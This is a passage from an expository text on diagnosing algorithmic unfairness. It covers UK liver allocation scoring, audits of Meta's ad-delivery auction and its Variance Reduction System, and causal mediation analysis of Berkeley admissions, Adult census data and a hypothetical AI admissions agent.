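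The developers had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, using two sources of data, so the fault wasn't visible in either model's coefficients. It appears when someone enters the same patient twice and changes only the cancer diagnosis. This test doesn't compare groups of real patients, so changes in donors or medical practice cannot explain the result.

According to a reader's summary beneath Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Raj and colleagues argued in a reply in *The Lancet* that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after early transplants because the cancer returns. That could justify a lower priority for some of them. But recurrence after a transplant belongs in M2, and it doesn't explain why adding a cancer diagnosis should lengthen a patient's predicted survival without a transplant.

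NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates on 4 October 2022 but kept the five-year limit. Narayanan and colleagues describe the update as a correction of the bias against cancer patients. In 2025 the organisation reviewed the whole scheme and invited patients to hear draft recommendations on 23 September, as announced in *NLOS* (2025) by PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease. In a joint response with other patient groups, PSC Support (2025) argued that longer records now exist and that the score should give more weight to years beyond the fifth. NHS Blood and Transplant's (2025) allocation policy, effective 3 October, lists changes to how many livers a centre may accept at once and to the criteria for splitting a liver, but none to the five-year limit. Later that year, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) said its statisticians were still helping to evaluate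 and implement any changes that the review required.

### Telling a faulty term from other changes

A wrong weight is usually easier to correct than a wrong horizon. The lung score already contained each patient's blood type, so new points could change the ranking immediately. In the liver example, reweighting would not help. If NHS Blood and Transplant multiplied M2 by a and M1 by b, the younger patient would score 5a − 3b and the older one 5a − b. The older patient stays ahead for every positive b because the younger patient's later decades are not counted in the score. Counting them would require much longer survival records, and predictions for a 30-year-old would rely partly on data from people who had transplants decades ago, when treatment was different.

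*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes simulations in which the score's developers allocated livers by M1 alone, by M2 alone and by the two combined, and compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life. This is an ablation in the sense used in the first section, but it cannot show the horizon's effect if all three versions use the same horizon.

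For either kind of fault, analysts can rule out changes in donors and candidates by rescoring past cases. The US transplant registry did this before the blood-type change. It used the proposed points to reorder each past donor's ranked list of patients, and assumed that whoever now held the original recipient's position would accept the lungs. The analysis predicted that type O patients would get transplants while less ill. A similar test for livers could rank each past list with horizons of 5, 10 and 20 years to measure the effect of the horizon, then repeat the rankings with everyone's age set to the same value in M1 to measure the effect of age on predicted need.

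Rescoring does not capture changes in practice, such as surgeons becoming more selective. To detect those, analysts need records of who ranked highest, who received an offer and who accepted it. If type O patients rank high but the lungs go to other patients, more blood-type points may do little to help them.

Before-and-after comparisons are most useful when only one term changes, as nearly happened in the September 2023 lung reform. The UK's 2018 liver reform introduced a new score and national sharing together, so their effects are harder to separate. The pandemic then disrupted the early data, and for several months in 2020 hospitals could give a liver offered for one named patient to another of their patients.

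Lyden and colleagues designed their analysis to imitate a randomised trial of two allocation policies. A real trial could randomise donors, using either the old points or the new ones to rank patients for each new pair of lungs. The same surgeons would receive offers under both sets of points during the same months. Because the two halves of the trial would share a waiting list, it could not isolate effects on waiting times or deaths, but it could measure how the points change the share of type O lungs that go to type O patients.

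## Job and housing advertisements: testing a hidden auction formula from outside

Unlike the authorities that allocate lungs and livers, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, discloses only the outline of the rule that decides who sees an advertisement. Whenever a user's screen has space for an ad, Meta runs an auction among the advertisers trying to reach that user, and the ad with the highest "total value" wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

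Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score rates the ad's content. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta chooses the bid for each user. Meta's models therefore control all three numbers, and advertisers see none of them.

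### Four ways to lose the same auction

Suppose an engineering firm's ad competes for the attention of one man and one woman. For the man, Meta bids 50 cents per click, predicts a 2% chance of a click and gives the ad a quality score of 0.5 cents. The ad's total value is 50 × 0.02 + 0.5 = 1.5 cents. The best rival ad's total value is 1.4 cents, so the man sees the engineering ad. The table lists four reasons the woman might not see it.

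| What differs for the woman | Bid (cents) | Action rate | Quality | Total value | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals bid more for women | 50 | 2% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Meta bids less on the firm's behalf | 40 | 2% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Meta predicts fewer clicks | 50 | 1.5% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| Meta scores the ad's quality lower | 50 | 2% | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The firm would see the same result each time. In the first row, its ad scores equally well for both people, and the gap comes from the bids in other advertisers' scores. The gap could also arise before any auction, because the firm targeted men or because more men were online that day.

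The last row assumes that the quality score can vary from user to user, but descriptions of the formula differ on this. In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) said that action rates reflected how users in general responded to an ad, and it put a particular user's interest under "quality and relevance", according to *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019). In the 2025 description, the prediction about the particular user is part of the action rate. A researcher who shows that Meta's predictions cause a gap therefore still doesn't know which term contains those predictions.

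### The price of reaching women

For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook ad for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths in 191 countries. They asked Facebook to show it to men and women over 18 and offered up to 20 cents per click, and later up to 60 cents in 29 countries where few people had seen the ad. Men saw it 2.53 million times and women 1.98 million times.

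Lambrecht and Tucker first considered whether the ad reached fewer women because women were less interested in it. Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131%). Women were also not scarce on Facebook, where they were more active than men. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached was not significantly related to four World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality. This last test is weak because each measure covered only 42 to 90 of the countries, and the researchers treated the rest as below the median.

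They concluded that women cost more to reach. Facebook's suggested bids, which averaged 45 cents, were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. The premium was largest for women aged 25 to 44, the ages at which the gap in impressions was also largest in absolute terms. The proportional gap matches the premium less closely. Men saw the ad 37% more often than women at ages 45 to 54 and 34% more often at ages 25 to 34, although the estimated premium was only 3 cents for the older group and 12 cents for the younger. The price paid per click was almost the same for both sexes, at 12 cents, but this is consistent with the explanation because an advertiser with a fixed maximum bid loses the expensive auctions.

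Among people who clicked on an online retailer's ads for household goods, women were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts, which may explain why other advertisers pay more to reach women.

The click rates are weaker evidence against the prediction explanation than they seem. In the engineering example, a bid of 50 cents beats a rival at 1.4 cents if the predicted click rate is above 1.8%, but it beats a rival at 1.7 cents only if the rate is above 2.4%. If women are expensive to reach, the ad goes only to women Facebook considers especially likely to click. They would click more often than the men who see it even if women in general were no more interested. A small survey helps because it asked people about their interest directly. The 75 men and 77 women rated their own likelihood of clicking at 2.05 and 2.11 out of 5, a difference well within chance. However, the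 survey didn't measure Facebook's predictions of their interest.

In smaller tests on Google, Instagram and Twitter, ads also reached more men than women. Instagram had by far the largest gap, with 9,595 impressions for men and 1,560 for women. Among the platforms with click data, men clicked more often than women only on Instagram, so predictions may have added to the effect of price there.

Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive". They ran a single ad and could not observe the auctions. They also tried running the ad for one sex at a time, which would have let them balance the audience themselves, but Facebook rejected these ads because its rules forbid employment ads that exclude men or women.

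### Changing the picture and keeping the budget

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw it at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. This is what one would expect if ads cost more to show to women, since a larger budget can win more of those auctions.

The researchers then kept the budget the same and varied the content. They ran an ad for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics at the same time, both open to all adults in the United States. On average, the bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% male and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% female. When they removed the text and replaced the pictures with blank ones, leaving only the links, the audiences were 48% and 40% male, respectively. Restoring the text changed little, but restoring the pictures brought the difference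 back.

In another run, the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women had reversed, but neither sex's click rate had changed significantly. Users' reactions are therefore unlikely to have caused the reversal.

In the most informative experiment, Ali and colleagues took five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, then made copies that were 98% transparent. Users saw each copy as a white square, although the file still contained the picture. Among US users as a whole, the pictures chosen to appeal to men reached audiences that were about 60% male and those chosen to appeal to women about 45%, and the invisible copies had similar results to the visible originals. Since people could not have told the white squares apart, the difference must have come from software that analysed the files and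 steered the ads accordingly.

To see whether this affects ads that matter more, the researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. The estimated white share of the audience for housing ads also varied, from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses. Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers built their audience from North Carolina voter records, taking white voters from some areas and Black voters from others, and inferred race from where each ad appeared. They repeated the housing test with the areas swapped, in case region rather than race explained the differences.

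### Price against prediction

The job ads ran at the same time, for the same people and with the same budget, so they faced the same rival bids. Ali and colleagues correctly argue that competition alone therefore can't explain why their audiences differed, but equal competition can still affect two ads differently. Suppose Meta predicts a click rate of 2.5% for one ad and 2% for another, for men and women alike. If the best rival scores 1.4 cents for a man and 1.7 cents for a woman, the first ad, with a total value of 1.75 cents, reaches both, while the second, with 1.5 cents, reaches only the man. The less attractive ad ends up with a male audience even though Meta predicted no difference between men and women.

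In the budget test, a fiftyfold increase in budget moved the share of men by a little over ten percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how large such an effect could be. The audiences for the job ads ranged from 15% to 90% male, a difference of about 75 points. High prices for women also can't explain an audience that is 85% female. Predictions based on the ad's content must account for most of these differences.

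Men received 56% of the careers ad's impressions, close to the share of men that Ali and colleagues found at their lowest budgets. Price could therefore explain the entire gap, although the comparison is loose because the two studies used different ads, countries and measures of the audience. A prediction that men would like the ad could also explain it. Lambrecht and Tucker would have needed to run a second ad with different content alongside the first to separate the effect of price from that of the prediction.

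The experiment with transparent pictures also gives some evidence about which term contains the prediction. It used Facebook's "reach" objective, under which the platform tries to show an ad to as many people as possible. If the desired action under this objective is just seeing the ad, the picture should not affect the estimated action rate. The steering would then have to come from the quality score or from the bids that Facebook placed. This inference is tentative because Facebook did not document how it calculated the terms under each objective.

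### Pairs of similar jobs

A platform could defend some of these differences by arguing that they reflect qualifications. More men than women have experience as lumberjacks, and US law lets employers prefer people who meet a job's genuine requirements. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test that rules out this defence. They advertised pairs of jobs with similar requirements at employers whose workforces differ:

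- Delivery drivers: 98% of the drivers at Domino's, a pizza chain, are men, while more than half of those at Instacart, a grocery service, are women.
- Software engineers: women hold 35% of the technical jobs at Netflix and make up 19% of all employees at Nvidia.
- Sales staff: women hold 62% of sales jobs in jewellery shops but 17.9% in car dealerships.

Both ads in a pair ran at the same time and targeted the same people, with neutral wording and pictures such as company logos. If s1 and s2 are the shares of women in the two audiences, n1 and n2 are the audience sizes, and s is the share of women in both audiences combined, the test statistic is

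Z = (s1 − s2) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n1 + 1/n2)]

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction means a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The researchers ran each pair on three separate audiences. On Facebook, all nine comparisons were significant, and the differences were in the same direction as those in the existing workforces. For example, a larger share of women saw the Instacart ad than the Domino's ad.

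On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was significant, and just barely. LinkedIn may still deliver job ads unevenly, because the test could easily have missed a real difference of five points. In one trial, women made up 49% of the Domino's audience and 54% of the Instacart audience, counting only people whose sex the researchers could infer. With a little over 400 people in each sample, that difference gives a Z of about 1.6 in absolute value.

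Pairing the jobs rules out qualifications as an explanation for the disparity, but not a real difference in interest. If women are more likely than men to click on an Instacart ad, Facebook's prediction may be accurate. Whether Facebook should use such a prediction depends on what job advertising is for.

The first tests used the "conversion" objective, under which the platform looks for people likely to take an action such as applying. The researchers then repeated the Facebook tests with the "reach" objective. The difference between paired ads shrank in all three job categories but remained significant in seven of the nine comparisons.

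Changing the objective is the closest an outsider can get to ablating the estimated action rate. The smaller gaps suggest that predictions of who will apply contribute to the skew. The remaining gaps suggest either that these predictions are not the only cause or that Facebook still predicts users' responses when an advertiser asks only for reach. An advertiser can't tell which, because choosing another objective changes the action being predicted without setting the term to a known value. The researchers also ran the two objectives at different times, so how much the gaps shrank is less certain than the differences within each pair.

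### Closing the gap through the bid

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. The system compares two figures for each group of users. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions that the target audience received on Meta in the past 30 days, and the delivery ratio is its share of this ad's impressions. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

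Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5 but men receive 40% of an ad's impressions, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Using the eligible ratio as the baseline accounts for differences in how much time each group spends online. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance must be at most 10% by sex for 91.7% of ads and by estimated race for 81%.

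When the variance is too high, the system multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number that makes the ad more or less likely to win. A model uses the latest variance figures and a numerical summary of the user to determine whether to raise or lower the bid. The system doesn't receive the user's sex or race.

Imana and colleagues tested the system in 2025 by running the same ad with and without it. They used ads for products such as hair care, golf and insurance, and switched the system on by declaring an ad to be about housing. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Variance by sex was already below 5% for most of the ads, so the system had less to correct.

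These figures make the ads that the system adjusted look somewhat closer to the target than they were, because the researchers couldn't see the true eligible ratios and estimated them from the average delivery of those same ads. The raw audience figures don't have this problem. In one set of tests, Black people made up 60–65% of the hair-care ad's audience without the system and 43–44% with it.

The bid adjustment therefore closed the gap, but this does not show that bids caused it. In the engineering example, raising the bid for the woman to 65 cents wins her auction in all four rows of the table, even those where a prediction or a quality score is at fault. The same happened in practice with the hair-care ad. The researchers chose it because they expected its content to attract a mostly Black and female audience, and the system corrected the result through the bid. Unlike an ablation, the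 Variance Reduction System adds an adjustment large enough to offset the gap, whatever its cause.

On average, ads reached 9.8% fewer people with the adjustment system on, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. The hair-care ad reached fewer people in both groups in four of six comparisons. Splitting an ad's $20 budget into four equal campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, also works without identifying the cause of the disparity, and it reached more people in every group in the vast majority of tests.

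Job ads benefited much less than housing ads. Meta has applied the system to job and credit ads voluntarily, without the settlement's targets. When the researchers declared the hair-care ad to be about employment or credit, 55–60% of its audience was Black, close to the result with no correction.

The settlement's measure can also miss a gap. It counts impressions, not people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance. It also gives every ad above the minimum size equal weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions, so Meta could in principle meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta does this.

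### What access to the terms would add

Outside experiments have considerably narrowed the possible causes. Running ads at the same time for the same audience rules out differences in targeting and in who is online. Pairing similar jobs rules out differences in qualifications, and using transparent pictures rules out users' reactions to what they see. The remaining explanation for the larger gaps is Meta's automated predictions about who will respond to an ad. Advertisers can't hold the estimated action rate or the quality score constant across users, so these experiments can't separate the effects of the two terms.

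Meta could do this with its own records. It could take past auctions, replace each ad's estimated action rates with that ad's average across all users, and work out which ads would have won. Repeating this with the quality scores and with the bids would show which term matters most. As in the triage example, the effects may not add up to the whole gap, because the bid multiplies the action rate. Recalculating old auctions also leaves out any changes in advertisers' later bids.

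The outside reviewer appointed under the US settlement could not do that analysis with the data it receives. Every four months, Meta gives it each housing ad's impressions by group but no cost data, and the reviewer doesn't run its own test ads. Imana and colleagues suggest giving auditors privacy-protected access to the outputs Meta uses to calculate total value.

### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

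Two European equality bodies have since ruled against Meta based on its ads' effects. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users, according to the legal site MediaLaws. The evidence came from test ads that the campaign group Global Witness had run in the Netherlands and five other countries. Meta showed ads for mechanic jobs mostly to men and ads for preschool teaching jobs mostly to women, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. A lawyer for Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch women's rights group behind the case, told Anadolu Agency in October 2026 that the tests used real vacancies with neutral pictures and wording (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*).

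The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira explains that the institute accepted this research as enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. Meta failed to rebut it. This puts the burden of explanation on Meta, which can see the terms. The complainants had to show the skew, but not whether it came from an action rate, a quality score or a bid.

France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system for distributing job ads treats users differently because of their sex, and that this is indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies make job ads non-discriminatory and gave them three months to respond (NDTV, *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*). Meta rejected the ruling on 4 November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against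 algorithm*, 2025).

Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Dutch institute said Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent the stereotyping. Meta could do that by applying the housing version of its Variance Reduction System to job ads, without finding out which term had steered the mechanic jobs to men.

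## University admissions and census income: what mediation analysis can recover from records

Researchers could test Meta's auction by buying their own ads, but nobody can rerun an old admissions round, so anyone explaining a gap in one has only the records of who applied and who got in. The best-known case for mediation analysis of such records is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025), the university admitted about 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and 35% of its 4,321 female applicants. In 1975 the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues compared men and women within each department and found no significant difference. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard for anyone to get into.

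Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications:

| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
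| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

When Freedman and colleagues gave each department the same weight for both sexes, the admission rates were 39% for men and 43% for women. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (2020) likewise describes the direct effect of sex, with department choice held fixed, as a small bias in favour of women. The size of this effect depends on whose choices one holds fixed. If the women had kept their own choices but faced the men's admission rates, 30.3% would have got in, the same as the actual figure. If the men had kept theirs but faced the women's rates, 51.5% would have got in instead of 44.5%. The results differ mainly because department A, which admitted women at a much higher rate than men, received 31% of the men's applications but only 6% of the women's. With women's choices held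 fixed, the effect is zero because women's advantage in department A is cancelled by their slightly lower admission rates in C and E.

An outcome can be unfair even when the direct effect is near zero. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes the 1975 article's conclusion that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields.

### An admissions agent with the same pattern

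Suppose an AI agent decides admissions to two departments, engineering and English. Equal numbers of men and women apply. Of the men, 80% choose engineering and 20% choose English, while 20% of the women choose engineering and 80% choose English. The agent admits 60% of engineering applicants and 20% of English applicants, whatever their sex:

men: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

women: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28

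The admission rate is 52% for men and 28% for women, a gap of 24 percentage points. If women kept their department choices but faced the men's admission rate in each department, 28% would still get in, so the direct effect is zero. If they also applied to departments in the same proportions as men, 52% would get in. The indirect effect, through department choice, therefore accounts for the whole gap.

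Suppose the agent's reward for admitting an applicant is the applicant's score minus two penalties. The penalty for supervision is 0.3 in engineering and 0.4 in English. The penalty for places without outside funding is 0.1 in engineering and 0.4 in English. The agent therefore admits engineering applicants who score above 0.4 and English applicants who score above 0.8. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group, this gives the admission rates of 60% in engineering and 20% in English.

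Without the funding charge, engineering would admit 70% of its applicants and English 60%, and the gap would fall to 0.06. Without the supervision cost, the rates would be 90% and 60%, and the gap would be 0.18. The funding charge therefore contributes three times as much to the gap as the supervision cost, but as in the tutoring example, the path effect can't separate the two terms. The gap might also come from limits on places rather than from the reward. If the university had fixed the number of places so that engineering could take 60% of its applicants and English 20%, any reward that filled the places with the highest scorers would produce the same gap.

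### Unmeasured common causes

An analyst who has only the records can estimate the direct effect by adding up, over departments d,

[P(admitted | man, d) − P(admitted | woman, d)] × P(d | woman)

Both sexes must apply to every department, and no unmeasured factor may influence both the choice of department and admission. The statistician William Kruskal raised the second condition in an exchange with Bickel, using an applicant's state of residence as an example. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests another possibility, that the women who applied to engineering schools in 1973 were over-qualified because only the most determined or able applied.

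In the constructed example, such a hidden difference can conceal discrimination. Suppose half of each sex is well prepared in maths, but the records omit this. Men's preparation doesn't affect which department they choose, but only well-prepared women apply to engineering. Engineering admits 90% of well-prepared men, 30% of other men and 60% of well-prepared women. English ignores preparation and admits 20% of everyone. The recorded admission rates are still 60% in engineering and 20% in English for both sexes. But if engineering had treated these women like equally prepared men, it would have admitted 90% of them, and women's overall admission rate would have been 0.34. The direct effect is therefore 0.06 and the indirect effect 0.18, whereas the formula gives a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 0.24.

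Without the missing variable, an analyst can still calculate limits. Imagine that everyone had to apply to department d, and take the women's admission rate minus the men's. Bhadane and colleagues use an established result that this difference lies between

P(admitted, d | woman) + P(rejected, d | man) − 1

and

1 − P(rejected, d | woman) − P(admitted, d | man)

For engineering, the limits are 0.12 + 0.32 − 1 = −0.56 and 1 − 0.08 − 0.48 = 0.44. The range is wide because nobody knows how engineering would have treated the people who applied to English. On the figures above, the range for Berkeley's department A is even wider, from −0.84 to 0.80, because most applicants of both sexes applied to other departments.

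If zero lies outside the range for some department, the records are evidence of discrimination. That would happen if 95% of each sex applied to one department and it admitted 90% of the men and 10% of the women. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of underlying rates that were plausible given the data for the six Berkeley departments, and every one was compatible with no direct effect. Many unfair processes would also fit, so they call the question of whether Berkeley was fair "undecidable" from these records.

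### Selection into the records

Selection can distort the total effect as well as its division. In the last example only the division was wrong, and the total was still 0.24. Suppose all men apply somewhere but only well-prepared women do, and preparation does not influence which department people choose. Engineering admits 90% of well-prepared men and 30% of other men, and English admits 30% and 10%. The women who apply, all well prepared, are admitted at rates of 60% and 20%. The records look the same as before. If these women had been men with the same preparation, and had chosen departments as men do, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of them would have been admitted. The total effect of sex for the women in the records is 0.50.

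Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that most causal fairness studies overlook this problem. Those studies usually assume that the background factors in their models are independent of each other and that nothing in the model causes the protected attribute. Together, these assumptions imply that the men who applied to law school would, had they been born female, look on average like the women who did apply. That would be expected in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the treatment, but it is hard to believe of law school in the 1950s, when many of those men would not have gone to college had they been women. The assumptions can also produce unfair comparisons. Someone who applies despite a severe disability is probably exceptional, but a model built on these assumptions would compare them with an average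 applicant without the disability.

Even if the assumption holds in the general population, selection usually breaks it. If both sex and grades influence who applies, looking only at applicants links sex to the background factors behind grades. Fawkes and colleagues list three possible defences, that there was no selection, that it was effectively random, or that its effects happened to balance exactly, but none fits law school applicants well.

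For one widely used dataset, they can rule the assumption out. The Adult dataset has records of 48,842 people from 1994 US census data, and researchers use it to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Women make up 33% of the dataset but 50.9% of the population, so a woman's chance of inclusion, as a fraction of a man's, was

(0.33 × 0.491) / (0.67 × 0.509) = 0.475

If the assumption held, every type of woman would be 0.475 times as likely to be included as she would be if she were a man. But the dataset includes everyone in the census data who meets fixed rules, such as working some hours and earning more than $100. A woman who meets them is certain to be included, so her chance as a man would have to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1, which is impossible for a probability. The records were therefore not guaranteed to be enough to determine the path-specific effects that two earlier studies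 estimated from the Adult data.

The corresponding threshold for women in the law school data is 0.79 (the paper's summary table lists 0.753, but its arithmetic gives 0.789). No inclusion rule shows that those data exceed the threshold, so the case that they do depends on how people come to apply. The same is true of Berkeley, where the records cover only people who decided to apply. Bhadane and colleagues set selection aside in their main analysis but note that allowing for it would add possible explanations and the verdict would remain undecidable.

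Fawkes and colleagues also prove that a predictor that is counterfactually fair under one of these models must give men and women in the data the same distribution of predictions. When the model is wrong, they argue, this equality is all the method achieves. An analyst who applied the method to the admissions agent would have to eliminate the 0.24 gap, although sex affects admission there only through department choice.

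### A variable on two routes

Measuring more variables does not always help. Suppose the records also show whether each applicant took advanced maths, and sex influences whether they took it. Among the men, 60% took advanced maths. All of these men apply to engineering, as do half of the other men. Among the women, 50% took advanced maths. Of these women, 30% apply to engineering, as do 10% of the other women. Engineering admits 80% of applicants with advanced maths and nobody without it, while English admits 20% of all its applicants. The application and admission rates for each department are the same as before.

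An analyst wants to measure the effect of sex on admission through department choice, excluding the effect of the maths course on how the engineering department judges a transcript. This means imagining, for each woman, the department she would have chosen as a man, with a man's chance of having taken maths, while the engineering department still sees the transcript she has as a woman. The maths course then has to take two values for the same person. Statisticians call it a recanting witness because it lies both on a path the analyst wants to measure (sex, maths, department, admission) and on one the analyst wants to exclude (sex, maths, admission).

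The effect depends on how many of the women who took maths would also have taken it as men, which no record can show. If all of them would, half of all women would apply to engineering with maths on their transcripts. Women's overall admission rate would then be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the effect would be 0.44 − 0.28 = 0.16. If only a fifth of them would, the rate would be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28 and the effect would be zero. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) gives the general rule that, in a model with independent background factors, records can determine a path-specific effect if and only if it has no recanting witness.

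An analyst can still get a definite number by asking a different question, about a narrower path. The effect of sex on department choice among people with the same maths record has no recanting witness. If women kept their own maths records but chose departments as men with those records do, their admission rate would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.45, so this effect is 0.17.

### Bounds, proxies and substitute effects

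Analysts who need an answer to the original question can report a range. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compute the tightest range. Background factors, however many there are, can affect a yes-or-no admission decision only by determining which function links its inputs to the result. Two sexes and six departments give 12 input combinations, and therefore 2¹² = 4,096 possible functions. The method finds the smallest and largest effect among all mixes of these functions that reproduce the records. In the maths example, it would return 0 to 0.16 if there are no hidden common causes. It can also handle hidden common causes and recanting witnesses together, but someone has to supply the causal graph, and each additional yes-or-no input squares the number of functions.

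Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, start without a known causal graph. An algorithm proposes graphs that fit the data, the analyst discards those that conflict with outside knowledge, and a sampling procedure gives a range for the effect across the rest. They applied this method to the Broward County risk scores and found that older age directly lowered the score. They also report a positive spurious effect of being African-American, meaning an association through shared causes such as birthplace. Closing the causal paths from race would not remove this effect, because it does not run along any of them.

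Proxy variables can sometimes replace a range with a single number. In *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, Wu, Bai and Cui (2026) consider the narrower effect, 0.17 in the example, when the recanting witness is missing from the records. Their method needs two proxies for the witness, which for maths might be an old test result and a later survey answer. Once maths, sex and the other recorded variables are fixed, the test result must carry no further information about department choice or admission. The survey answer must depend on sex only through maths, so the method fails if men exaggerate what they studied. If the variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the hidden variable. Certain equations linking the proxies to the outcome must also have solutions. The method does not answer Kruskal's objection, because it still assumes that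 department choice and admission have no other unmeasured common cause.

Another option is to redefine the effect. A "recanting twin" is a random draw from the values the witness could take, and it replaces the person's own value on one of the paths. In the maths example, engineering would see a maths record drawn at random from all the women's. Records can determine the resulting effects, and each is zero if its path influences nobody. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, compared these effects with the original ones in 320 simulated settings with non-linear relationships and effects that differed in direction between people. Across four scenarios, the two versions differed in sign in 5–43% of cases and in which path mattered more in 15–56%.

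In the constructed example, the original effect along the route from sex through maths and department to admission lies between −0.17 and −0.01, while the substitute is +0.01. The original effect is negative because it assigns some women a department that suits a different transcript from their own. An analyst looking for a faulty reward term would draw opposite conclusions from the two about whether this route helps or hurts women. They agree if the outcome is linear and maths and department do not interact, but here the interaction is strong, since maths matters in engineering and not in English.

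### The loss in accuracy from closing a path

In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) measure how much accuracy a system loses when it can't use a particular path. They train the best predictor they can with certain effects removed, then remove another and train again. The increase in loss is the path-specific excess loss. For example, a model that predicts the agent's admissions from department alone has a mean squared error of 0.20. Without the department, the best prediction is 0.4 for everyone, and the error rises to 0.24. Removing the path eliminates a gap of 0.24 between groups and increases the error by 0.04.

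The increase in loss attributed to closing a path can depend on which paths are already closed, so Plečko and Bareinboim assign Shapley values to the direct, indirect and spurious effects. To compare the effects, they divide each one's reduction in disparity by its increase in loss.

They applied this to 2018 US census data on government employees, predicting salaries with gender as the protected attribute. Removing any of the three effects did not make the predictions more accurate. Removing the indirect effect, which runs through factors such as education, family status and type of work, reduced accuracy the most. Removing either the direct or the indirect effect substantially narrowed the gap between men and women, and removing the direct effect narrowed it most per unit of accuracy lost. These results assume no hidden confounding. They also cover only government employees, so the doubts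 about selection in the Adult data may apply here too.

The same accounting could connect a path to particular terms in a reward. If the admissions agent had to use one cut-off for both departments, it would choose 0.6. The average contribution from scores per applicant would rise from 0.30 to 0.32, but the supervision cost would rise from 0.13 to 0.14 and the funding charge from 0.07 to 0.10, so the total reward would fall from 0.10 to 0.08. Closing the department path raises the funding charge by three times as much as the supervision cost, which matches their shares of the gap. This calculation requires access to the reward, whereas calculating the path effects required only records.

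### Can sex or race be a cause?

All of these effects compare a person with a version of that person who has a different sex or race. Some statisticians reject such comparisons, arguing that there is "no causation without manipulation" and that it is unclear what changing someone's race would involve. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) notes one common reply: researchers can instead study perceived race, which they can manipulate by changing the name on a job application or hiding a candidate's appearance.

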